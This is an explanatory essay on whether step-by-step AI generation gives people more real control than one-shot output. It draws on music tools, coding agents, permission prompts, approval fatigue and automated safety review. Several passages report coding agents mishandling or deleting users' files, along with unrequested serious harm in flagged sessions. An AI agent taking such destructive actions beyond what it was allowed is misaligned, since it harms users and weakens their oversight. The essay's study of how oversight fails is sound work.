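# Does step-by-step generation give people more real control than one-shot output?

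## What step-by-step generation, one-shot generation and control mean

Generative AI systems produce text, images, music, video and computer code from instructions in ordinary language. Some produce a complete output, which the person can then accept, change or ask for again. Others build the output in parts and let the person intervene along the way. Companies tend to advertise the second approach as giving people more control. When the music company Suno released a new family of models in September 2026, its chief executive promised "more control at every step" (Shulman, 2026, *Introducing v6*). Whether extra steps give people more control depends on what they can do at each one and on what "control" means.

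Nora, for example, wants a song for her brother Daniel's fortieth birthday, in eight sections: an intro, a verse, a chorus, a second verse, the chorus again, a bridge, a last chorus and an outro. In version (a), she types a single prompt asking for a warm folk song about a man who is turning forty and cannot cook, and the system returns three minutes of audio. In version (b), the system makes two takes of the intro, and she picks one or asks for others. Once she has picked an intro, the system does the same for the first verse, and so on to the outro. Eight choices between two takes allow 256 possible songs, though they may differ a great deal or hardly at all.

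In version (a), *one-shot generation*, the system produces a complete output from one instruction, and the person doesn't act on it until it is finished. In version (b), *step-by-step generation*, the system produces the output in parts, and the person can see and alter each part before the system makes the rest. That chance to intervene partway through is the most important part of the definition, so if Nora receives a whole song and then replaces the bridge, she has used one-shot generation followed by an edit, even if the software displays the song as eight coloured blocks. If she dislikes the song and runs the prompt again, reworded or not, she is *re-rolling*, which means generating the whole output again and choosing among the results.

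Step-by-step and one-shot generation both exist as products. ElevenLabs' *Composer* describes a tool in which a user builds a song section by section, generates several takes of a verse or chorus and compares them side by side. Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs adds section-by-section song editing to ElevenMusic* dates the launch to 25 August 2026 and lists similar section editing from Suno and Google. Researchers make the same distinction in other media. *Step-by-step Layered Design Generation* (2025) contrasts single-step image generation with a system that adds one layer to a graphic design per instruction, so a designer can adjust each layer by hand. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that runs a whole task in a single pass with PISTA, the researchers' own agent, which pauses after each step.

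### Internal steps and steps a person can use

Nearly all generation already happens in steps inside the model. Many language models produce one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each depending on the tokens before it, so a "one-shot" essay of a thousand words may have taken well over a thousand internal steps. Image diffusion models begin with random noise and remove it over many rounds, guided by the prompt. Some text models now work similarly. DiffusionGemma, described in Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, starts from a block of 256 random tokens and refines all of them together.

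None of this gives the reader of the essay any control, because she cannot object to one token before the model commits to the next. If the text appears on her screen as the model writes it, she can press stop, but that is a crude veto. Pausing at every token would give her too many decisions, each too small to have an opinion about. A step is useful for control when a person can see it and act on it, and when it is big enough to mean something to her. PISTA follows a similar rule, in which the agent pauses when it changes data or formulas or makes a decision that shapes later steps, and groups the low-level operations in between.

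A model's "error correction" can be confused with user control. In Google's comparison, text diffusion can revise any position in the block, whereas a token-by-token model cannot go back over what it has written. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Diffusion*, about an experimental model of the same type, promises users "greater control". But the model makes these corrections without a person's involvement, replacing tokens that have come to look improbable as the rest of the block takes shape. Such a model might make a good editing tool, but any control would then come from the person's editing.

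Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it does not by itself change the answer, though it may feel like supervision. *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that current model architectures do not natively pause at each stage of reasoning for confirmation or correction; developers can only imitate this by chaining separate runs together. In the paper's own method, the user waits until the model has finished, then edits the written reasoning like a document with tracked changes. The software highlights the edited passage, removes most of what came after it, and sends the result back to the model with the original question. The correction can affect the answer only because the software is built to return it to the model.

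Other designs let users intervene in different ways. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) displays the reasoning as a tree whose nodes the user can add, edit, delete or regenerate before requesting a response based on the edited tree. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) separates inspection from intervention. Selecting a passage to inspect it doesn't affect the model, while annotating the passage and applying the change opens a new branch of the conversation and preserves the old one. Commercial products offer simpler controls. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, that model could show a plan of its thinking at the start, and the user could redirect it while it was working.

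### Four kinds of checkpoint

A *checkpoint* is a point where the work stops, or can be stopped, for a person to approve, reject, edit or choose. Four kinds recur across tools for coding, spreadsheets, music and images, and they differ greatly in how much they leave the person to do.

A *permission prompt* is a request for a yes or no to one action. It is the typical checkpoint in coding agents, programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands on someone's computer. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, its agent Claude Code, when in Manual mode, stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, has an "approval policy" that determines when it must stop and ask. The person can allow or block the action, and can often reduce the number of future prompts too. Some of Claude Code's prompts, for example, include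 an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the person's place. Auto mode is now the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions. Its automated reviews may prevent plenty of harm, but they are not checkpoints in the sense defined above, because no person makes the decision. In Nora's case, a permission prompt would let her approve or refuse generating the bridge now, but not say what sort of bridge she wants.

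In *plan approval*, the person accepts, edits or rejects a proposed plan before the work starts. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a plan, and ordinarily it cannot edit the source code until the user approves. The user can accept the plan and let the agent run, accept it but review each edit, send it back with changes, or rewrite it in a text editor. ElevenLabs' *Composition plans* describes a plan format for songs, with up to 30 chunks that each have their own lyrics, length in milliseconds, and lists of styles to include and avoid. The software can draft such a plan from a prompt, and the user can change it before any audio exists. Nora could use the plan to fix the words of the second verse and ban the ukulele. She could not judge the tune, because the plan does not contain one, and she would get the whole song at once after approving the plan. Plan approval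 can therefore come before what is otherwise one-shot generation.

Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, describe a method similar to plan approval for images, stories and video. Their system draws a graph of its interpretation of the user's request, with solid borders around things the user mentioned and dashed borders around things the model inferred. The user can correct the graph before the system generates anything. They want users to intervene that early because a polished first version tends to anchor people, so their later changes stay close to what the model happened to produce.

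A *local edit* changes one part of an output and leaves the rest as it was. Shulman says Suno's v6 lets a user change the word "love" to "light" in a lyric without rebuilding the song. One way to keep the rest fixed is to copy it. In ElevenLabs' *Music inpainting*, the plan for a revised song can combine chunks of new audio with unchanged slices of the stored original. Edits are harder to contain in a spreadsheet, where a new formula alters every cell that depends on it. When a user of PISTA edits a step that later steps rely on, the agent opens a new branch, regenerates the later steps from the edited state and keeps the original sequence for comparison. The parts of a song also depend on each other, though less strictly. If Nora moves the chorus to another key, the bridge may sound wrong even though none of its notes have changed.

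The remaining kind is a *choice among alternatives*. Suno's *How to Use*, a guide to its song editor, describes the basic form, in which the user previews two versions of a new section, then commits one to the song or regenerates. Wang and Pushkarna's system offers choices earlier, as clarifying questions with three to five possible answers and a "You Decide" button that lets the model answer. The user doesn't need to be able to describe what she wants, as long as she recognises it when she hears it. But she can choose only from the options offered. If both versions of the second verse are mournful, Nora can pick the less mournful one, but to get further she needs a way to reject both and say why.

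In version (b) of the song, as described so far, the person chooses among alternatives at every section. Real tools mix the kinds of steps freely, and eight permission prompts count as eight steps just as eight local edits do. We therefore learn little about how much a person can do from knowing only that a tool works step by step.

### Three tests of control

People use "control" for at least three things, and each needs its own test.

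*Steering* means making the result follow what the person wants. If she had wanted something else, the result would have changed to match. Suppose a second Nora uses the same tool but wants a dry, slightly cruel song. If both women get much the same song, neither of them steered it. Getting different songs isn't enough to show steering, because re-rolling an identical prompt also produces a different song each time, even though nobody's wishes have changed. An experimenter could test for steering by assigning people different goals and asking judges to match the outputs to the goals.

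*Error catching* means noticing a mistake or harmful action and stopping or correcting it. Here the question is whether the person would have stopped a planted error. Researchers plant errors because in ordinary use nobody knows how many people missed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one such test. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the research firm running the study recorded whether the tester approved it. A fair test also has to count false alarms, since someone who rejects everything would catch every error without finishing any work.

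*Felt control* is how much control the person reported, usually on a rating scale. Wang and Pushkarna use a related term, "sense of agency", which they define as "the feeling of being in control of one's own actions and their outcomes". They measure it separately from ownership (the feeling that the work is one's own) and authorship (willingness to take public credit for it). Drawing on earlier psychology, they argue that a person's sense of agency does not reliably match what they contributed, and that nobody can calculate it from how the work was split between user and machine. If that is right, a questionnaire cannot replace the other two tests, or vice versa.

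The three can easily diverge in the song example. Suppose that in version (b) the two takes of each section are nearly identical. Nora picks between them eight times and may well report that she was in charge. But the other Nora, picking from the same takes, would have ended up with almost the same song, so the workflow provides felt control with very little steering. Now suppose that in version (a) Nora writes the full lyrics into her prompt and specifies the key and tempo. If she had wanted a different song, the words and tempo would have been different, so she has steered a good part of the result, although she may feel that she only typed and waited.

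Step-by-step generation can make errors easier or harder to catch. If the singer congratulates Dennis instead of Daniel in the second verse, version (b) should help Nora notice because it presents that verse on its own. But if both takes contain the wrong name and she is busy comparing the guitars, she will miss it. Even a bare permission prompt after each section would let her stop the error if she was listening to the words, though it would give her almost no power to steer the song. Other mistakes are hard to notice in single sections. The second verse may repeat the joke from the first, or the last chorus may be noticeably faster than the others. Each part sounds fine alone, so she will notice the fault only when she plays the whole song, which she does from the start in version (a) but may never have to do in version (b).

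These possibilities underlie a dispute with three main positions. The first is that small steps give people real power because each decision comes while it is still easy to change. The second is that checkpoints turn into *rubber-stamping*, approval without examination, as the requests pile up. The third is that people judge a whole draft better than its fragments, so they should see one early and revise or regenerate it. When someone claims a machine-made work as their own, a related question in copyright law is whether a human determined the work's *expressive elements*, meaning its particular words, shapes, sounds or arrangement as distinct from the idea behind it. That question is closest to the steering test, though the legal standard of authorship has conditions of its own.

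## The case that small steps give people real control

Most defenders of small steps are researchers who build interfaces for AI agents or working programmers. They object that in one-shot generation, the system makes every decision before a person sees anything. Sabouri and colleagues, who built the spreadsheet agent PISTA, write that the user of an ordinary agent "receives a destination without having shared the journey". On this view, people control a result by taking part in decisions while they are still open, and a careful review at the end is a poor substitute. Four arguments support this view, some much better than others.

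### Early mistakes are cheaper to fix

Suppose Nora wants a song the guests can clap along to, but the intro comes out in waltz time. If she notices at once, she loses a few seconds of audio, but once the system has written seven more sections in waltz time, replacing the intro won't fix the song.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured this effect in coding agents. They made 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 open-source projects, and an agent had to carry out each request on whatever code the previous one had left. Hidden tests graded every request, but the agent never saw the results. Ten agents, including ones running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, completed on average 95% of individual requests and 51% of the chains. That gap does not by itself show that early mistakes harmed later work, because an agent with an independent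 5% chance of failing each request would complete only 36% of the chains.

The better evidence is that requests failed about twice as often after an unnoticed mistake, though this is partly because hard requests tend to follow one another. To account for that, Cuadron and Gupta also ran the same requests on the original developers' correct code, where the requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often. The agents eventually repaired only 14 to 33% of the tests that failed, depending on the model.

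A very small intervention helped. After each failed request, the researchers reported that verification had failed, without saying why, and allowed one round of repair. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, and a successfully repaired mistake no longer hurt the next request. However, the repairs also broke some things that had worked before. Cuadron and Gupta advise users to check each piece of work before building on it.

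No people took part in this experiment, though, and the messages came from tests that were always right, so it shows how much a check helps if somebody notices the mistake. The steps were also large. The agent handled a complete request in each one, so the result supports pausing between features but provides little evidence about approving individual commands.

### People find out what they want by seeing it

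Nora may not know that she wants a dry song until she hears a sentimental one. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, turn this idea into a formal model. Let *I*ₜ be the set of requirements that a user has formed by turn *t* of a conversation. She can ask only for things in *I*ₜ. The set grows when the system's response shows her, or directly asks about, a more specific requirement that she was already disposed to want:

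*I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ ∪ {new requirements that the response brought up}

In this model, asking someone "What tone would you like?" doesn't help if she hasn't formed a view about tone, but she may realize she wants restraint after reading an overly emotional draft.

The researchers trained a language model to help users in this way and randomly assigned 75 people to write a story, poem or essay with that model or one of two untrained versions. Of those using the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% and 72% of those using the untrained versions. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. The ratings measure satisfaction, so we can't tell from them whether anyone's text came closer to what they wanted.

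A larger difficulty is that people need something to react to before they can discover what they want, and a complete draft is often enough. In the paper's opening example, the user learns what she wants from a series of whole essays. The best reason to show her parts instead is that finished work discourages changes. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed ten people AI-generated software interfaces and asked what they would keep or change. The participants proposed 332 changes, but several said that a polished look had kept them from thinking about changes, and one said that after seeing the finished version he could imagine nothing better. Wang and Pushkarna raise a similar concern about anchoring.

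Showing options can also waste time. According to *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a taxonomy of AI creative tools, designers often make users react to candidates even when the users already know what they want. If Nora has already written the words of the second verse, she needs somewhere to type them, and four takes with other words won't help her.

### A local edit keeps what was already right

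Regenerating a whole result throws away the good parts with the bad. It also stops people from asking for small changes. One participant in the interface study was afraid the system "would not know where 'here' is" and would redesign everything, so he decided to request only big changes. He lost control over the small changes he wanted, and counting his prompts would not reveal that loss.

The fear has some basis. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave models pairs of editing tasks that should cancel out, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merging them again. A perfect model would return the original document. After 20 such edits, the three best models they tested had corrupted about 25% of the content on average. Newer models have since outperformed those three. The tasks also deliberately reworked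 whole documents, so the figure doesn't measure how often a request to change one word damages the rest. When the researchers gave four models tools for making targeted changes, the models' scores fell by about 6 points on average, partly because they still tended to write out whole files.

A request for a small change produces a local edit only if the software holds the rest fixed. Even then, people may hesitate when the parts depend on each other. Before finishing PISTA, Sabouri and colleagues tested a simpler prototype with eight people. All of them found it useful to correct a single step, but five were reluctant to do it because they could not predict how the later steps would be affected. The branches in the finished version are a response to that problem.

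### A finished surface hides decisions

Sabouri and colleagues see taking part in the work as a way to catch errors that a later review would miss. Suppose an agent fills 500 cells using a formula that skips rows it should have counted. The finished sheet shows 500 plausible numbers. To find the error, the user has to work backwards from the numbers, or happen to click on a cell and read the formula. If the agent instead pauses when it writes the formula, she has one formula to check against what she would have done herself. They conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better tools for reviewing finished work will not be enough.

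The argument is strongest for spreadsheets and code, where the output can look right while the logic underneath is wrong. It is weaker for a song, which has no hidden formulas. If the singer says "Dennis", Nora can hear it in the finished recording just as well as in the second verse alone. The argument also assumes that she keeps checking each step, but her attention may fall as the number of steps grows. Taking part does not necessarily improve the final result either. In the PISTA experiment, people completed about the same share of their tasks with the stepwise agent as with the ordinary one.

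### Counting the choices in a song

A made-up example shows why choosing among parts can be so powerful. Suppose Nora generates eight complete three-minute songs, listens to all 24 minutes, and keeps the best. She has made one choice among eight, which is 3 bits (a bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, and 2³ = 8).

Now suppose a step-by-step tool gives her four takes of each of the eight sections. Her choices can produce 4⁸ = 65,536 different songs, which is 16 bits of choice. Hearing every take requires 12 minutes, the length of four songs. She gets more than five times as many bits as with one-shot output, in half the listening time.

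Choosing section by section can also produce a better song. Suppose one take in four of any section is good by Nora's standards, and each take is good or bad independently of the others. The chance that at least one of four takes is good is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68%, so she should end up with five or six good sections out of eight. The best of eight whole songs would have about four, because she would have to accept each song's bad sections along with its good ones.

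These calculations depend on two assumptions that may not hold for real music. One is that the takes differ in ways Nora cares about. If they differ only in the amount of echo on the guitar, the calculation still gives her 16 bits, but she has almost no control. If she can distinguish only two kinds of take in each section, she has at most 8 bits. This problem occurs in practice. Kim, Lee and colleagues found that their models' options often had too little variety to help people, and some participants called the suggestions "a bit standardised".

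The sums also hold only if the parts fit together. A singer's voice has to stay the same throughout, so the voice Nora accepts in the intro is the voice of the whole song. She chose it from four options, whereas eight complete songs would have given her eight. If the voice matters most to her, picking from whole songs gives her more control over it. She may also pick a lovely intro and find out only later that no good chorus can follow it.

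Finally, the count includes only Nora's choices among takes. Her original prompt, which asked for a folk song about a man who cannot cook, had already ruled out almost every possible song. A typed correction can similarly narrow the options for one section, and may give her more control than choosing among four takes.

### Nineteen developers and 33 issues

The most direct comparison of the two ways of working comes from programming. In *Sharp Tools* (also published as *Why AI Agents Still Need You*), Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 Microsoft developers using an AI agent on 33 unresolved bugs and feature requests. The developers usually worked for about an hour, in open-source projects they had contributed to before. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model. It could search the project, propose edits and run commands, and the developers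 could accept or reject its changes. The researchers asked them to use the agent for everything and make only small changes by hand.

The developers chose their own strategies. Some gave the agent the entire issue and asked for a solution, which the researchers call one-shot. Others divided the issue into subtasks and moved to the next only when they were satisfied with the last. An issue counted as a success if the developer was happy to submit the patch, or would be after configuration or tests that did not fit into the session. The developers succeeded on 16 of 29 issues, excluding four that they dropped for unrelated reasons. The table compares success rates by what the developer did.

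| What the developer did | Success rate if yes | Success rate if no |
|---|---|---|
| Worked through subtasks instead of one-shot | 83% | 38% |
| Gave the agent expert knowledge of the project | 64% (14 of 22) | 29% (2 of 7) |
| Wrote some code by hand | 79% (11 of 14) | 33% (5 of 15) |
| Debugged or tested by hand | 53% (10 of 19) | 60% (6 of 10) |

Developers who worked through subtasks were also more involved in other ways. They sent an average of 11 prompts per issue, compared with 7 for one-shot users, and were more likely to read the existing code themselves. When they asked for code changes, they more often added something the agent could not have learned from the issue, such as a project convention. Asking for revisions was also associated with success, and developers who never asked the agent to refine its code succeeded only 30% of the time. Testing by hand made no visible difference,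 which counts somewhat against the idea that the benefit of small steps comes mainly from checking.

The gap between 83% and 38% is large, but it is hard to know how much of it the steps caused. One developer said he trusted the agent with self-contained issues and guided it through those that touched several parts of the code. If others did the same, the stepwise group had harder issues, and the true benefit is larger than the gap. But people who know a project well can divide up an issue more easily, and they might have succeeded either way. The two groups also overlap, because some one-shot attempts turned into stepwise work after the first result disappointed.

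The measure of success is also weak because it depends on the developer's own satisfaction, and someone who has built a patch piece by piece may simply feel better about it. With only 29 issues, one different outcome moves a group's rate by several percentage points, and the researchers warn against generalising. The agent is also old. Today's agents complete about 95% of single requests in Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark. Those requests are carefully specified, unlike many real issues, but a one-shot user would presumably do much better now than in early 2025.

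A good test would randomly assign developers to a strategy, with matched issues and a current agent, and have someone else judge the patches. The closest studies fall short of that, and one favors one-shot output. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Usage of Generative AI Models in Student Learning Activities*, gave 12 students access to GPT-3.5 for a short programming problem. The six who pasted in the whole problem produced programs that passed an average of 495 out of 500 tests, while the six who asked for code piece by piece averaged 207. Several of the stepwise students did steer the result, but they led the model through a flawed plan. But the students chose their own strategies, and the problem was small enough to fit in a single prompt, which is where one-shot generation should do best.

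In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 computer science students built a website with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that left them to write or adapt it themselves. The agent's users did the first task more accurately but understood their own code much less, and were not much better at extending it without help. This fits the claim that people learn by taking part, though the experiment compared two kinds of tool, not two sizes of step. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) draws on observations of 19 developers to describe how they supervise coding agents, but it does not compare strategies.

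### What experienced developers choose to do

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) studied how people with at least three years' professional experience normally use agents. ("Vibe coding" means trusting an AI's code without carefully reviewing it.) They watched 13 developers for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025.

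The observed developers kept the agent's tasks small. Two had plans of about 70 steps, but neither ran more than six steps at once, and the median was 1.8 steps per prompt. One developer wrote out three steps for a new feature and told the agent to do only the first. Nine developers working within their expertise reviewed every change. Three working on unfamiliar tasks did not always read the code, but they watched what the program did and sometimes refused to let the agent install extra software. In the survey, 28 people described agents as suitable for following a well-defined plan and 2 as unsuitable. For producing code that needed no checking or changes, 5 found them suitable and 23 did not.

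This is good evidence that many experienced programmers want to work in small steps, but weaker evidence that they are right to, because the researchers did not compare results between people who worked in small and large steps. They recruited the survey's respondents through AI-related projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, so enthusiasts are probably overrepresented. Programmers also broke work into small, reviewable changes long before AI agents existed, and may do so now partly out of habit. One respondent said he had needed to split tasks into fairly small pieces a few months earlier to get good results, but newer models handled larger ones surprisingly well. The 1.8 steps per prompt may therefore reflect the limits of agents in 2025 as much as the control developers wanted.

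## The case that checkpoints turn into rubber stamps

Every argument for small steps assumes that people keep reviewing each one. Critics of checkpoints expect that after enough pauses, people will approve whatever comes up.

Some programmers say they approve AI agents' permission requests with little or no review. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission prompts, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee who reads each request called it exhausting.

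However, 76.6% also said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or gain higher privileges. They may be clicking quickly through harmless requests and saving their attention for dangerous ones, which would be sensible. A survey can't show whether they would notice a dangerous request, and psychologists have found several reasons why they might not.

### People tune out a warning they have seen before

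*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured it in a field experiment, described in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). For three weeks, students installed phone apps from what they believed was an independent app store. Before each installation, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had passed a quiz on that list.

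The analysis covered 102 students, who saw fewer than five warnings per weekday on average. Over the three weeks, the share of risky apps they refused fell from 87% to 64%. It fell to 55% among students whose warning screen always looked the same, but only to 76% among the others, for whom the researchers kept changing the screen's appearance.

In the researchers' statistical model, each additional unchanging warning lowered the odds of refusing a risky app by about 2.7%. The average student saw 71 warnings. Compounded over that many, the effect reduced the odds of refusal from about 8 to 1 to slightly better than even.

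Inattention probably explains much of the decline, because changing the look of the screen prevented about two-thirds of it. That change should not have helped if the students had installed a few risky apps, seen that nothing bad happened and concluded that the rule was pointless. They also still cared about the risky permissions, rating their concern at 6 out of 7 on average at the end. Some of the inattention wears off, since the students refused more often after a day or more without a warning, but coding agents can produce dozens or hundreds of prompts in a day.

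### Rare dangers are easy to miss

More than a third of the warnings in the app store were about risky apps. Harmful requests from a coding agent are presumably much rarer, and rarity makes things easier to miss. *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, by Wolfe and colleagues, is a foundational study of this effect in tasks where people look for a target among other items. When the researchers cut the share of trials that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

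Psychologists analyse such results with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell targets from other things (her *sensitivity*, d′) from how much evidence she needs before she reports one (her *criterion*, c). Let H be the share of real targets that she reports and F the share of harmless items that she reports by mistake. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then:

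d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A hypothetical reviewer stops 84% of harmful commands and 16% of harmless ones, which gives her a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. After weeks of harmless commands, she demands more evidence before objecting, and her c rises to 1. She now stops only about 2% of harmless commands, so she interrupts the work much less, but she misses 50% of harmful ones, up from 16%. Her d′ is still 2, so she can tell the two apart as well as before.

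In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people became much readier to answer that nothing was there when targets were rare. The shift was about 1.8 standard deviations, with no consistent change in sensitivity. Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that journals favoured striking results and that the true effect is smaller.

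The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Developers get similar feedback each time they approve a command and the work carries on normally, so they keep seeing evidence that requests are safe.

A higher criterion may not fully explain the misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most missed rare targets to lapses of attention. The remedy depends on the cause, since a reviewer who expects no danger needs a reason to expect some, while one whose mind has wandered may only need a break. Finding a shape in a picture is a different task from judging a shell command, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over.

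### People defer to the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to examine a question less closely once an automated system has answered it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews research on this bias, including a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues. People make errors of omission, failing to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, following its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Automation can therefore replace one set of mistakes with another. According to work by Parasuraman and Manzey that Green cites, the bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify what the system does.

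Green also cites London police officers who used live facial recognition. They judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate, though nobody required them to follow its advice. Developers are prone to the same error at a permission prompt, because the agent has already chosen the command and they are responding to its recommendation.

People don't always defer, however. Judges in several American jurisdictions regularly overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, and Green concludes that these overrides usually made matters worse. A reviewer who rejects more is therefore not necessarily exercising better control.

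### Checking may not seem worth the effort

Approving without looking can also be a reasonable decision. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of verifying an AI's answer against the benefit. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes verification easier, and do little otherwise.

We can write the choice at a single prompt as an inequality. Checking is worthwhile when

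p × q × L > k

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, q is the chance that checking would reveal the harm, L is the loss that stopping it would avoid, and k is the cost of checking. Suppose one request in 2,000 is harmful, a check would expose half of those, and the harm would cost the developer a day's work (eight hours, or 28,800 seconds). The expected benefit of checking is 28,800 ÷ 4,000, or about 7 seconds. If the check takes 20 seconds, she is right to skip it.

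Now suppose the agent has access to her company's live database, and a mistake would take up 100 days of her colleagues' time. The benefit of checking rises to 12 minutes, so she should check. But she may value her colleagues' time less than her own, and the prompt may not make clear which situation she is in.

Existing prompts often make q low. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. The typical prompt shows a command but not its effects, so someone who approves "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever that script contains. Because these reports are all about failures, we can't use them to estimate how often review works. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human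 Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares approval systems, similarly finds that most prompts consist of a raw command on a single line, the least informative format. Plans and displays of proposed file changes give the user much more information.

### What Claude Code's users approved

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for many customers, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and took it as a sign that many people were clicking by reflex.

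An approval rate of 97% proves very little by itself. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who stopped every harmful request and no others would approve 99.9% of requests, and one who never read them would approve 100%. Users rejected 3%, probably often because they wanted the agent to do something else. To learn whether they were paying attention, we need to know how often they approved requests they should have refused.

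By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts bypassed. These users may have decided rationally that checking was not worth their time, but they can no longer catch problems at the checkpoints they removed.

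#### The planted command

The strongest evidence comes from the planted-command test mentioned earlier, for which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Each saw one dangerous command, and they stopped 143 of the 1,053 (13.6%). Auto mode's automated check stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked 6 that the check allowed. The other numbers in this table are calculated from these by subtraction.

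| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If these testers had also reviewed every command, they and the automated check would together have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, while the check alone stopped 89%. The testers would have added little because they stopped only 5% of the commands that the check allowed, compared with about 15% of those it stopped. The 5% figure is uncertain because it is based on just six cases.

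The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's performance stayed level. This fits habituation, but fatigue within a session can't be the main reason testers stopped so few overall, because they approved about 83% of dangerous commands near the beginning. Anthropic also doesn't say how the research firm chose when to show the dangerous command. If the timing was not random, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

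A more serious problem is that the testers were not working on their own code. They worked in an environment made only for the study, where a destructive command could do little damage. L in the inequality above was therefore close to zero, and a tester who realised this had little reason to read the prompts. Developers protecting their own files might do much better. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

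Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the automated check in this experiment. In its earlier post, the check had blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff, so it probably didn't reach 89% by blocking nearly everything. But the testers may have thought nothing was at stake, while the check applies the same rules regardless. The experiment is good evidence that a person's click doesn't guarantee she has read the prompt, but weaker evidence for 13.6% as an estimate of what developers catch at work.

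#### Plans and commands

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic interprets this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more often. They may, but a plan also contains many more things to disagree with. Suppose a plan contains 16 decisions, and a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, the same as for a permission request. The chance that she objects to at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. She could therefore reject plans 13 times as often without giving each decision any more attention.

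A developer may also reject a plan because she prefers another approach, even if the original would have done no harm. The 39% is therefore better evidence of steering than of catching errors, and we can't tell from it whether anyone read the other 61%. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people approve whatever appears at a checkpoint. The rubber-stamping argument is much stronger for frequent yes-or-no prompts than for plans.

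The case is weaker still when a checkpoint offers a choice among alternatives. Nora can't simply say yes to two takes of a verse, because she has to pick one. She might still pick the first take every time without listening to the second, and a count of her choices wouldn't show that.

#### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real use in May and June 2026. It had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such analysis, for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

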